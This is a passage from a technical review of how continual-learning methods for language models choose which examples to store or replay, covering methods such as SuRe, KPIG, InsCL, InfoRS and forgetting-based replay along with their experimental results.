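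The definition of $D$ suggests the opposite. One of the models it covers is the current one, or something close to it, and a buffer of the highest-loss examples has the highest average loss under that model of any buffer its size. In the earlier example of ten old examples, nine have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 4.0, so the true average is 0.49. The two highest-loss examples average 2.05, a gap of 1.56. A random pair has a gap of 0.39 when it misses the hard example and 1.56 when it includes it, or 0.62 on average. If later training raised the hard example's loss to 20, the true average would be 2.09 and the high-loss buffer would average 10.05, so the gap would grow to 7.96. The high-loss buffer could still have the smaller mismatch in some cases, but nothing in the paper shows why that should be typical.

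The justification Hazard and colleagues offer is importance sampling, a way of estimating an average by drawing the influential items more often. It works only if each item is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of being drawn. With $N$ examples and a probability $p_e$ of drawing example $e$, the estimate from one draw is

$$\frac{\ell(e)}{N\,p_e}$$

If we draw from the ten examples in proportion to their loss, the hard one has a probability of 4.0/4.9 = 0.82 and each easy one 0.1/4.9 = 0.02. Dividing the drawn example's loss by ten times its probability gives 0.49, the mean loss, whichever example we draw, which is why importance sampling is attractive. Without this division, the average over many draws would be 3.28, nearly seven times too high.

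SuRe does not reweight the examples it replays. Reweighting could not make the buffer represent all the old data, because SuRe always keeps the highest-ranked examples and the others have no chance of being selected. Replaying high-loss examples at full weight also pushes the model in a different direction from retraining on all the old data, even though these examples contribute more to the full gradient.

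The large gradients can also have side effects. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing new medical text for a model to learn from. Training on the highest-perplexity text gave the best perplexity on medical text, 7.0 against 7.6 for random text, but it lowered accuracy on five general benchmarks by 5.2 points on average, compared with 3.5 for random text and 2.2 for the lowest-perplexity text. These examples were new rather than replayed, so the extra forgetting is not evidence against a high-loss buffer, whose gradients favour the old tasks. Those gradients may make the new task harder to learn, though, which would fit the lower average performance on the four T5 tasks.

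Results from ordinary fine-tuning suggest that a small set of hard examples can represent a dataset badly. *Rethinking Data Selection* tested the highest-perplexity examples from a broad mixture of instructions. With 1% of the data, the model scored 11.5% on a set of hard reasoning problems and 6.5% on a Python coding test, compared with 47.4% and 30.8% for a random 1%. The two methods scored about the same on MMLU, and most of the gap on the reasoning problems had closed by 5% of the data. The paper also tested taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster of similar examples, which is much like combining a quota with a loss ranking. This did no better than taking a random example from each cluster, and did worse when the budget was small. The model had no earlier task to remember, but SuRe's final quota of 2% per task falls in the range where choosing hard examples did the most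 damage.

The bound gives a good reason to improve both the buffer and the stability of training, but it does not show that high-loss examples make a better buffer, a claim that depends on the experiments.

### Tests by other researchers

The closest independent test used loss to choose which stored examples to replay, not which examples to store. In *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained T5-large with LoRA on the same fifteen tasks, replaying four old examples with every sixteen new ones. They compared sampling uniformly from the buffer with sampling each example with probability proportional to its current loss.

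With 300 examples in the buffer, drawing by loss reached 68.9% and uniform drawing 66.1%. Their worst runs ended at 53.8% and 42.3%, respectively. With 3,000 examples, uniform drawing did better, at 64.1% against 61.8% for loss. The standard deviations were between 4.5 and 7.5 points, so neither gap is reliable. If the reversal is real, it may be because a larger buffer contains more outliers, which drawing by loss keeps selecting.

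Two other studies found no gain in accuracy. One, *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026), fine-tuned a small Llama model to turn descriptions into regular expressions (patterns for matching text), replaying examples from earlier in the same training run. Accuracy was 85.0% with uniform replay and 83.4% with a rule the paper calls hard replay. A control that applied the extra loss to the current batch reached 81.2%, and Pu and colleagues conclude that replay itself matters more than the rule for choosing examples. Their hard rule apparently uses errors in matching internal representations, so it is similar to selection by loss but not the same.

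*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) tested storing only high-surprise examples on a sequence of 1,000 image classes. This halved the buffer and scored 84.2%, against 83.7% for replaying from the full store. The paper treats the difference as noise and describes the benefit as saved space. It did not compare the rule with storing a random half of the examples, which might have done equally well, since three examples per class already gave 78.8%.

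### Wrong labels and unlearnable text

A high loss may mean that the recorded answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of a task's 1,000 labels are errors and the model has learned the rest well. If we score the examples after training, the 50 with wrong labels will have the highest losses, and they could fill all 20 places the task still has in the replay memory at the end of the task sequence. A random sample of 20 would contain one error on average.

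This problem mostly doesn't affect SuRe's whole-sequence score, because the label contributes so little to it, but the score favors unlearnable text. Each digit of a random serial number has a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 however long the model trains, and garbled passages or text in an unfamiliar language also score high. These examples take up replay slots without teaching the model anything that transfers.

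To filter out such examples, InfoRS updates its small Bayesian model on each example and checks how well the model then predicts that example's label. If the prediction is still poor, InfoRS discards the example as an outlier. Subtracting a reference model's loss serves a similar purpose.

A related score is the rise in an example's loss after an update. Sun and colleagues describe how wrong labels can make this score misleading. If an update makes the model more confident in the true label, the loss on the wrong stored label rises, the example looks forgotten, and replaying it undoes the improvement. In their image experiments, however, choosing examples by this score did about as well as uniform replay at most levels of label noise. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels wrong, the results were 15.0% for this method and 14.3% for uniform replay. With 60% wrong, they were 6.2% and 5.1%.

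Those results offer limited reassurance about selecting by loss. A mislabelled example's loss rises only when an update moves the model away from the wrong label, but it is high all the time. Repeatedly choosing examples to store or replay by their loss would therefore favour the mislabelled example almost every time.

### The need for task boundaries

SuRe requires known boundaries between tasks, both to set the quotas and to rank a task's examples before training on them. The ranking requires all of the task's data at once and one extra run of the model over each new dataset. Most rival methods in these benchmarks also rely on known boundaries, but reservoir sampling does not.

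If the examples arrived in a continuous stream, the method would have to score each batch on arrival. The first few batches of each new kind of data would then get the highest scores and take most of the places in the buffer, whether or not their examples were hard, as probably happened in the BERT experiments. Hazard and colleagues suggest detecting changes in the data automatically, or rebalancing the buffer during training, but they leave both to future work.

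Even when the boundaries are known, the quotas depend on how the developer divides the data into tasks. The fifteen-task sequence includes four sentiment datasets (Yelp, Amazon, IMDB and SST-2), which together get 80 of the 300 places. BoolQ, the only set of yes/no questions about a passage, gets 20. Merging these four sentiment datasets into one task would cut their share to 25 places, without any change in the examples or their losses.

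## Selecting by information gain

A high loss shows that the model predicts an example badly, but not that replaying the example would help. Scores based on information gain are meant to capture that benefit, but replay research uses the term for quite different measures. KPIG measures whether a model responds to the decisive words of an instruction, InsCL measures how unusual an instruction's topics are, and InfoRS measures how much an example would change a small statistical model of the labels. No replay method for language models seems to use the mutual-information score, which is the Bayesian meaning of information gain.

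### Replaying the tasks a model half-listens to

He et al. designed KPIG (key-part information gain) after noticing that training on one task could spoil a model's answers on another with a similar instruction. They trained a model to sort merchants into categories and tested it on sorting items, a task it had never trained on. The share of its answers that named a category not allowed by the item-sorting instruction rose from 36.4% to 49.6%.

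On Super-NaturalInstructions, KPIG works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a task's instruction with an input and output, and lists the key parts. It then rewrites the instruction 30 times, for instance by adding a constraint or making a general term more specific, and lists the key parts of each version.
2. When a new task arrives, draw N = 10 random examples from every earlier task and compute the key-part gain of each with the current model.
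3. Average the gains within each task and pick the M = 10 tasks with the lowest averages.
4. Add the 100 examples drawn from those tasks to the new task's data (about 580 examples) and train on the mixture for one pass.

The rule picks tasks, not examples. If a task has a low average gain, all ten of its sampled examples enter training, including any with a high gain. An example with a low gain is left out if its task's average is high. KPIG draws its candidates from all the earlier training data, so it is a retrieval rule and assumes that the developer has kept that data.

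By the last of the 88 tasks, the model must score 870 examples, each with and without the mask, to choose 100. This takes about a minute per task. Total training time was 340 minutes, compared with 200 for plain sequential training and about 300 for DynaInst, the entropy-based method of Mok and colleagues.

Because of its decay factor, the score can miss when a model ignores an instruction that matters mostly later in the answer. He and colleagues set the factor to 0.3 for these tasks, so the first token of an answer carries at least 70% of the total weight and the first two at least 91%. One task limits a story title to three words, but the fourth token has a weight of only 0.008, so a model that ignored the limit could still get a normal score.

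### The added loss on masked instructions

KPIG also changes how the model trains. With $x$ for the complete input, $p_t$ for the current model's predictions and $p_{t-1}$ for those of a frozen copy from before the new task, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\Big(p_t^{\beta}(\cdot\mid\mathrm{mask}(x))\,\Big\|\,p_{t-1}^{\beta}(\cdot\mid\mathrm{mask}(x))\Big),\qquad \beta=2-\min(G,1)$$

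JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. The ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ raises the probability of the correct answer when the model sees the whole instruction. The added term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.02$, discourages the model from changing its predictions when the key words are missing. Together, the two terms train the model to improve by responding to the key words.

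The temperature $\beta$ flattens both distributions before the comparison. A temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 into 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. A lower gain $G$ gives a higher temperature, which is meant to leave more probability for other tokens. But with a decay factor of 0.3, the gain cannot exceed 0.43, so $\beta$ cannot fall below 1.57. He and colleagues report gains of 0.15 to 0.30 for one task, which give temperatures of 1.70 to 1.85. The temperature therefore varies little between examples, and any benefit probably comes mostly from flattening the distributions rather than from adjusting the temperature for each example.

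### What KPIG achieved

He et al. trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 88 tasks one at a time and held out another 40. Their P-score averages quality measures suited to each task, such as accuracy or ROUGE. Their V-score averages the rates of three violations, so lower is better: wrong format, answers outside the permitted options, and wordiness. The last four rows of the table are versions of KPIG, each with one component changed.

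| Method | P-score, trained tasks | P-score, held-out tasks | V-score, trained tasks | V-score, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 43.2 | 43.8 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| One task after another | 35.1 | 25.9 | 12.0 | 24.1 |
| All tasks together | 59.8 | 41.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| DynaInst | 50.9 | 38.7 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| KPIG | 52.2 | 42.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| KPIG, entropy replay and no masking | 48.3 | 41.2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
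| KPIG, no added loss | 52.9 | 39.4 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| KPIG, no rewritten instructions | 52.5 | 41.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| KPIG, no dynamic temperature | 51.7 | 40.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

KPIG beat DynaInst by 1.3 points on trained tasks and 3.8 on held-out tasks. The other three set-ups grouped tasks by category or used a private Chinese dataset, and KPIG led in those by 0.9 to 2.3 points on trained tasks and 2.5 to 3.2 on held-out ones. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the original model kept the highest P-score on held-out tasks, so KPIG's advantage there was a smaller loss of performance. On the Chinese dataset, KPIG improved on the original model's held-out score of 39.1, scoring 47.8 and 49.7 in the two set-ups. Joint training did best, with 49.9.

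The comparison is somewhat tilted towards KPIG because He and colleagues tuned its settings for the best average P-score on trained and held-out tasks, the same measure they report, while the rival methods mostly kept the settings from their own papers. They give no standard deviations and did not test random replay. They also found that replaying more tasks and more examples raised scores on trained tasks but clearly lowered them on held-out ones, so the best amount of replay depends on which kind of task a developer cares about.

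The version with entropy replay scored 3.9 points lower than the version with key-part gain on trained tasks and 1.3 lower on held-out ones. The two differ in more than the replay rule, because the entropy version also applies the added loss to complete instructions. This keeps the model's predictions on the new task close to those of a copy that has not learned it, which works against learning. The entropy version also scored 2.6 points below DynaInst on trained tasks although both replay by entropy, so something other than the replay rule lowered its score.

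On held-out tasks, the entropy version still beat DynaInst by 2.5 points, compared with 3.8 for KPIG. Most of KPIG's lead there therefore doesn't depend on key-part gain, and probably comes from the rewritten instructions and the added loss.

The version without the added loss is more informative about the replay rule, since it still chooses tasks by key-part gain. It beat DynaInst by 2.0 points on trained tasks and 0.7 on held-out ones. But unlike DynaInst, it trains on rewritten instructions, and DynaInst has its own loss term. He and colleagues report no test that isolates the replay rule by keeping the loss and instructions fixed and changing only how the method picks tasks, with random choice as one of the options.

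### Changing the instruction after training

He et al. also examined whether the gain tracks instruction-following. In one trained task, the model reads a line of dialogue and identifies whether the user or the agent is speaking. They wrote six new versions of the task's instruction, and the average gain on them correlated with the P-score (r = 0.83, calculated from their figures) and with the V-score (r = −0.93). This is some support for the measure, but it rests on six wordings of one task, and part of the correlation is automatic because the gain depends on the probability of the correct answer.

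They then changed the instruction to require "user" and "agent" in lower case. During training, the correct answers had been "User" and "Agent".

| Model | Lower-case answers, as required (%) | Capitalised answers, as in training (%) | Average key-part gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 70 | 0 | 0.13 |
| One task after another | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All tasks together | 0 | 99 | 0.07 |
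| DynaInst | 0 | 100 | 0.04 |
| KPIG | 71 | 22 | 0.19 |

This is the best evidence that KPIG works as intended, though the test measures only the form of the answer. The original model followed the new rule, but 69 of its 70 permitted answers were "agent", so it was hardly doing the task.

The model trained on all tasks together also ignored the altered instruction, although joint training is the usual remedy for forgetting. Half-listening is therefore a different problem from forgetting. Choosing examples by half-listening may mean replaying tasks that the model still performs well under their original instructions.

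### Scoring the instruction instead of the model

KPIG's scores change as the model learns. The score in InsCL does not depend on the model at all. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InsCL*, use GPT-4 to label each instruction with tags for its intentions, merge tags that mean the same thing, and add up how rare the tags are:

$$\mathrm{InsInfo}=\sum_{t}\ln\frac{N}{f_t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of instructions so far and $f_t$ is the number that carry tag $t$. Suppose there are 100 instructions. One has two tags, one shared by 20 instructions and the other by 5, so its score is ln 5 + ln 20 = 4.61. Another has a single tag shared by 25 instructions, so its score is ln 4 = 1.39. If both belong to a task with 200 replay places, the method gives 154 places to the first instruction and 46 to the second, then fills them with random examples of each.

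All examples under one instruction have the same score, which some surveys leave unclear. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) refers to "sample-level informativeness", and *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes the method as prioritising semantically rich samples. A model that has mastered a task would also receive the same replay data as one that has forgotten it.

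InsCL combines this score with a rule for how much to replay from each task. It represents instructions as vectors and computes the Wasserstein distance between each old task's instructions and the new task's. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. Old tasks get replay in proportion to their distance from the new one, so if two old tasks lie at distances of 0.3 and 0.1 and there are 400 replay examples to allocate, they get 300 and 100.

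Wang and colleagues grouped 765 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions into 16 categories and trained LLaMA-7B on one category after another, updating all its weights. Each replay method replayed an average of 200 examples per earlier category. They measured relative gain, the model's ROUGE-L on each earlier category as a percentage of the score of a model trained only on that category. After the last category, their method, InsCL, scored 3.0 points higher than random replay and 28.0 points higher than no replay.

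InsCL's lead over random replay was smaller over the whole course of training. Averaged over all stages and three task orders, relative gain was 80.8 with no replay, 92.0 with random replay and 93.7 with InsCL, so random replay alone accounted for almost nine tenths of the improvement. Adding only the instruction score to random replay gave 93.5, and adding only the distance rule gave 93.3. The lead was 2.5 points when the categories ran from hard to easy and 1.0 when they ran from easy to hard, an order that caused less forgetting with every method.

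Some of this lead may come from balanced sampling across tasks rather than from choosing informative instructions. Each category contains about 48 tasks on average, and a random draw from the pooled category favours the largest ones, whereas InsInfo gives each instruction a share that does not depend on the size of its task. Equal shares might have done as well, but Wang and colleagues did not test them. A rule that replayed only the instruction least like the current task's averaged 86.2, well below random replay, so coverage clearly matters in their results.

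Their analysis of 200 answers per category, all with lower ROUGE-L after training without replay, supports He and colleagues' concern about instructions. In program execution, code and comprehension, more than 80% of these answers were unrelated to the instruction. In most other categories, the model still attempted the right task but did it less well.

### Surprising but learnable examples

InfoRS is closer to the Bayesian sense of information gain. Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, place a small Bayesian linear model beside the neural network. It predicts labels from the network's internal features, and it learns only from the examples in the buffer $B$. For a new example $e$ with label $y$, the score is

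$$\underbrace{-\ln p(y\mid B)}_{\text{surprise}}\;+\;\eta\,\underbrace{\ln p(y\mid B,e)}_{\text{learnability}}$$

Surprise is the linear model's loss on the label before it has seen the example. Learnability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the same label afterwards, so it is close to zero when the example was easy to learn and very negative when the model still gives the label a very low probability. The factor $\eta$ sets the weight given to learnability.

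Suppose the linear model's plausible weights give the same predictions for the four invented items as the model versions did. Observing A once for the disputed item then raises the probability of A from 0.475 to 0.86. For each of the other items, the versions all make the same prediction, so observing the label doesn't change it.

| Item | Surprise | Learnability | Score with η = 1 | Score with η = 3 |
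|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Unsure | 1.08 | −1.08 | 0 | −2.16 |
| Mislabelled | 3.91 | −3.91 | 0 | −7.82 |
| Disputed | 0.74 | −0.16 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

With $\eta$ = 1 the score is how much learning an example reduces its loss, and only the disputed item has a positive score. Sun and colleagues prove that this score is never smaller than the information gain from the actual label, which is 0.49 for the disputed item. InfoRS thus approximates the quantity Kirsch and Gal recommend when the label is known, without the difficulty of computing it for a whole neural network. Updating the linear model for one example takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of features, and in the experiments InfoRS took only a little longer than reservoir sampling.

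The score also depends on what the buffer already contains. Each stored example of one kind makes the next less surprising, so no single kind should fill the buffer.

### Why InfoRS keeps the lottery

Sun and colleagues first tried a greedy rule that replaced the least informative stored example whenever a sufficiently better one arrived. Because examples of a new task are most surprising when the task begins, the rule discarded old examples right away. The model doesn't need new examples in the buffer at that point because it is already seeing plenty of them, while the stored old examples are its only protection against forgetting. In a test that swapped random examples into the buffer at different moments, early swaps led to lower final accuracy.

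InfoRS therefore uses the score only as an entry condition. Once the buffer is full, an example enters ordinary reservoir sampling if its score exceeds the running average by a set margin. The sampling then decides at random whether to store the example and which stored one it replaces. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, split into five tasks, with a buffer of 200 examples. To unbalance the data, Sun and colleagues trained on one task for 3, 10 or 30 times as many passes as on the others.

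| Storing rule | Balanced | 3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 50.3 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 32.9 |
| Class-balanced reservoir | 48.4 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 48.9 |
| Greedy information rule | 45.0 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 46.2 |
| InfoRS | 52.6 | 51.1 | 46.7 | 42.1 |

InfoRS beat plain reservoir sampling at every level of imbalance, and its lead grew from 2.3 points to 9.2 as the imbalance increased. But the class-balanced reservoir, which uses no score, beat InfoRS by 6.8 points at the greatest imbalance. InfoRS is most attractive when the developer does not know the classes or tasks and so cannot set quotas. On balanced data its advantage is small and inconsistent. It was 0.4 points ahead of plain reservoir sampling on a harder set of photographs and 1.5 points behind on handwritten digits. Forgetting on balanced CIFAR-10 was almost the same with both methods (43.5 points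 against 44.1).

The unbalanced task repeated the same images many times, which suits a rule that rejects familiar examples. InfoRS would probably be less effective at limiting a task that is large because it contains many different examples.

The weight on the learnability term, $\eta$, needs tuning. On CIFAR-10 the best value was about 3, and both zero and large values did worse. On the harder photographs, 1 was better than 3. With only 25 examples in the buffer, learnability made little difference, because surprise dominated the choice and outliers were not a problem.

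All of these experiments used images. The linear model has one output per class, which is manageable for ten or a hundred classes. For free text, it would need one output per token in the vocabulary and a way to combine the scores from different positions.

### The mutual-information score

Sun and colleagues also tested a score that ignores the label and measures how much an example reduces the entropy of the linear model's weights:

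$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(1+h^{\top}A^{-1}h\big)$$

Here $h$ is the example's feature vector and $A$ summarises the features of the stored examples, so the score is high for inputs unlike those in the buffer. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this reduction does not depend on the label, so it equals the mutual-information score. The score was competitive with the label-based scores on both sets of photographs.

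No published replay rule for language models appears to rank examples by mutual information. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists recent replay methods for large models, and none of them ranks examples this way. The closest methods work on other kinds of data. *CLOPS* (2020), which deals with physiological signals, runs each example through the network several times with dropout and stores the fraction of each task with the highest BALD scores. *Prior-free Balanced Replay* (2024) prioritizes examples with high mutual information because they are more likely to belong to rare classes. *InfoCL* (2023) deals with text classification, but its training tries to increase the mutual information between inputs and their internal representations, and it stores typical examples.

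*Distilling What Matters* (2026) computes the score for a language model in distillation, where one model trains on another's outputs. It turns on attention dropout at a rate of 0.1, since many models come with dropout disabled, then runs the text through the model several times and averages the mutual information over token positions. For replay, scoring with ten such runs would take ten times as much compute as scoring by loss.

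Information gain is a reasonable score to try because a high score means that slightly different versions of the model give different answers, and training on a later task produces a slightly different version. But dropout disturbs the network at random, whereas a new task pushes the weights in a particular direction, so the score may show which answers could change but not which ones will.

A ranking by mutual information can also fill the buffer with near-copies, because two similar examples get equally high scores even though the second adds little. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* avoids this by scoring a whole set of documents at once. Its score adds two terms of the form

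$$\ln\det\Big(I+\beta\sum_{e\in S}g_e\,g_e^{\top}\Big)$$

where $g_e$ is the gradient for document $e$ and $\beta$ is now a scaling constant. One term emphasises the weights on which the pretrained model's predictions depend most, and the other the weights on which they depend least. In a Bayesian linear model with these gradients as features, half of such a term is the information gain from the whole set. If one document contributes ln 4 = 1.39, an exact copy adds only 0.56, while a document whose gradient points in an unrelated direction can add another 1.39.

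The method chooses new text to train on, not old examples to replay. Training TinyLlama on a billion medical tokens chosen this way gave better results on medical text, and less forgetting, than a replay strategy that used ten billion tokens. Choosing new data carefully can therefore partly replace replay.

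## Selecting by how much has been forgotten

A model can predict an old example badly because it has forgotten the example or because it never learned it. The current loss may be the same in both cases. Some researchers therefore rank old examples by how much worse the model now predicts them, and replay those it once predicted well.

Suppose the latest training leaves the loss on a list of serial numbers at 2.3 but raises the loss on an ordinary paragraph from 0.1 to 0.9. Ranking by loss selects the serial numbers for replay, while ranking by the increase in loss selects the paragraph. Ranking by increase still favours a mislabelled example that the model once memorised, because its loss rises when the model stops repeating the wrong label.

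A forgetting score needs a record of how well the model did before, and it reacts only after the model has forgotten something. It also cannot help decide what to store at the end of a task, because the model has not yet forgotten any of that task's examples, so they all score about zero. Most of these methods are therefore retrieval rules, which choose what to replay from data already kept, and several assume that all the old data is still available.

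### From predicted to measured forgetting

Maximally interfered retrieval, from 2019, avoids the delay by predicting forgetting before it happens, but it has to repeat the estimate for every batch. Reducible loss, which Mindermann and colleagues introduced in 2022, added the comparison with a reference model. They were not studying forgetting, but if the reference is an earlier version of the same model, the score is the rise in loss since that version.

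Smith, Valkov and colleagues (*Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning*, 2024) kept all the old data and assumed that computation was the scarce resource. Checking every old example for forgetting would be far too slow, so they treated the choice of dataset as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each earlier dataset is like a slot machine with an unknown payout. At each step, their method measures the rise in loss on a few examples from every earlier dataset and updates a running average for each dataset. It then picks datasets at random, with a strong preference for those with higher averages, and draws a random example from each pick. With their settings, a dataset whose average rise is 0.3 gets about 88% of the replay when the only other dataset has an average rise of 0.1. Each replayed example replaces a new one in the batch, which keeps the amount of computation constant.

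Smith and colleagues updated the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using LoRA, on five text datasets in turn. They reported loss on a scale where 0 is a model retrained on everything and 100 is the model before any fine-tuning. Final loss was 137.5 without replay, 44.1 with uniform replay and 12.9 with the bandit. When they shortened training so that it took about as long as training without replay, the bandit's loss rose only to 14.6. The gains on three image sequences were much smaller, from 30.4 to 23.7 in the best case and from 35.9 to 34.8 in the worst. They had picked the text datasets because their losses varied a lot after fine-tuning, which suits a method that exploits uneven forgetting. Their rule also chooses only among datasets, and examples within each dataset are drawn at random.

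### New and old text compete for places

*Replay on Demand*, from September 2026, applies measured forgetting to continued pretraining on raw text. The developer does not set a replay share. New and old texts compete for places in every batch, as follows:

1. Train a copy of the pretrained model on the new domain alone until its loss stops falling. This copy is the specialist.
2. Compute and store the specialist's loss on every new text and the pretrained model's loss on every old text.
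3. At each training step, draw 2,048 blocks of 4,096 tokens, about half of them new and half old, and compute the current model's loss on each.
4. Subtract the stored loss. For a new text, the result estimates how much the model still has to learn. For an old text, it is how much the model has forgotten.
5. Train on the 1,024 blocks with the highest scores, whatever their source, using the ordinary loss.

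For example, a batch might have four places and eight candidates, four old texts and four new ones. At the start, the current model is identical to the pretrained one, so the old texts score exactly zero. If the new texts score 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, they fill the batch. Later, the new texts might score 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, and the old ones 0.30, 0.08, 0.01 and −0.02, so the batch would hold two of each. In the experiments, the replayed share of the batch grew from zero to between 19% and 32% towards the end of training.

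The method uses two reference models because a single one trained on both kinds of text would build in a compromise between learning and remembering, which the developer would have to choose in advance. The paper derives both scores from Mindermann and colleagues' argument by letting the held-out data include both new-domain and general text. The pretrained model can serve unchanged as the reference for old texts, because it has already seen trillions of tokens of general data and a little more held-out data of the same kind would hardly change its loss on them.

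The derivation implies, as the paper points out, that an ideal Bayesian learner would score about zero on every old text. It would barely forget, because a few billion new tokens are little evidence compared with the trillions it had already learned from. In practice, scores on old text measure how far ordinary training departs from that ideal. The score still estimates how useful a new text is for predicting held-out data, but for old text it is better understood as a measure of forgetting.

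Putting both scores on one scale is also a decision to weight a rise of 0.1 in the loss on old text equally with a potential fall of 0.1 on new text. Weighting the data by the number of tokens, as Bayes' rule would, makes retention about 4,000 times as important as learning new text for the 12-billion-parameter model in the experiments. A fixed replay share of 20% implies a weight of 0.25 on retention. The method removes the need to set a replay ratio, but a developer who cares more about retention would need to add a weight, which the paper leaves to future work.

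### Results on legal and German text

The main experiments adapted Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an open model from Nvidia, to legal documents or to German. Replayed examples could come from the model's own pretraining data. Every run in the table trained on about 12 billion tokens. The paper measures adaptation by the loss on held-out text from the new domain. It measures forgetting by the rise in loss on held-out general text and by the average drop in accuracy on four groups of multiple-choice tests (knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability). Lower is better in all three columns.

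| Domain and method | Replay share | Loss on new domain | Rise in general loss | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, no replay | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Legal, fixed share | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Legal, fixed share | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Legal, fixed share | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Legal, competition | 21% | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| German, no replay | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
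| German, fixed share | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| German, fixed share | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| German, fixed share | 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |
| German, competition | 24% | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |

On legal text, the paper compares its method with a fixed replay share of 10%, because the two learned the new domain equally well. General loss rose by 0.071 with the method and 0.125 with the fixed share, a 43% smaller rise, and accuracy fell by 4.9 points rather than 6.7. But the method replayed twice as much old text. With a fixed share of 20%, which is close to the method's average, general loss rose by 0.082 and accuracy fell by 5.5 points, so the method had a much smaller advantage, with almost the same loss on legal text. Each condition was run only once, and the paper warns against reading anything into small gaps between neighbouring results.

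The German results are more convincing. With this method, the model forgot about as much as with a fixed replay share of 32%, but it learned German better, with a loss of 1.788 against 1.813. It even did slightly better than a model trained on German alone, although about a quarter of its batches were old text.

### Why the gain may not come from choosing old texts

The replayed texts came mostly from the sources the model was forgetting. In the German run, the more the model forgot a source when trained without replay, the more often that source's texts were selected (r = 0.88). The most vulnerable web text was selected at up to 2.1 times its share of the replay data, while maths textbooks, which the model remembered well, were selected less often than their share. An ablation in the same paper suggests that this targeting does not explain the good results.

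The ablation compared the full method with three simpler versions that held the replay share constant at the full method's average. The simplest drew both old and new texts at random. Choosing the old texts by reducible loss, and so by how much the model had forgotten them, left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same. Choosing the new texts by reducible loss as well improved learning of the new domain. Forgetting fell substantially only in the full method, where old and new texts competed for the same places, and learning also improved further.

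Competition also moves replay towards the end of training, when the model has more to recover and less to learn. And because an old text is replayed only if it scores higher than a new one, replay mostly displaces new text that the model has already learned. Either change could explain the gain, even if the method picks old texts no better than chance. The four versions didn't include one with the same rising share of replay but random old texts, which would help to separate these explanations.

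A further experiment supports this. The researchers recorded the batches that the method chose for a 12-billion-parameter model, then trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on German with the same batches in the same order. The larger model's general loss rose by 0.076, compared with 0.130 for a fixed replay share of 32%, and it learned German slightly better. It lost slightly more accuracy, at 2.7 points against 2.3. The batches were chosen before the larger model's training began, so its own forgetting did not affect the selection. Either models of different sizes forget much the same things, or the order and amount of replay matter more than the exact texts.

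### What it costs

At each step, the method scores twice as many texts as the model then trains on. This adds about two thirds to the step's computation, because scoring needs no gradients and, as a rule of thumb, computing gradients takes about twice as long as making predictions. Training the specialist takes another full run on the new domain. For a developer starting from nothing, the total computation is roughly that of 2.7 ordinary runs, not counting the stored reference losses.

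*Replay on Demand* matched the number of tokens each model trained on, but not the total computation. With fixed replay and about twice the tokens, general loss rose by 0.057 on legal text and 0.051 on German. Both rises were smaller than with the competition method, although the model learned the new domains a little less well (0.976 and 1.808). But a developer who does not know the right replay share would have to try several, and three trial runs take more computation than one run of the competition method with its specialist.

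Smaller models can do much of the extra computation. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model guided by a 4-billion specialist did about as well as one guided by a specialist of its own size. Its loss on German was 1.796 and its general loss rose by 0.013, compared with 1.790 and 0.028 with the 9-billion specialist. If a small model does the scoring and the large model reuses its list of batches, the large model needs no extra computation. This worked for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model using a list from the 4-billion model.

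### Weaker gains with substitute data

Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so the Qwen experiments replayed Nemotron's data instead. The method still did well as measured by loss. When the 9-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text, its general loss rose by 0.031, compared with 0.075 for a fixed 10% replay share at equal adaptation.

The competition method did less well on the multiple-choice tests. In the German run, the 9-billion-parameter model lost 6.1 points with this method, which replayed 16% old text, and 5.2 points with a fixed share of 17%. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 10.7 and 9.0 points, respectively. For both models, general loss rose more with the fixed share, even though accuracy fell less. The competition method's shortfall was mainly in reasoning and mathematics.

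The paper attributes this to Qwen never having fully learned Nemotron's data, which let it lower its loss there by learning that text instead of recovering what it had forgotten. A score that compares the current model's whole predicted distribution with the original model's would avoid this problem, because any departure from the original counts as forgetting. The paper did not test this score because it requires storing or recomputing the original model's predictions for every token.

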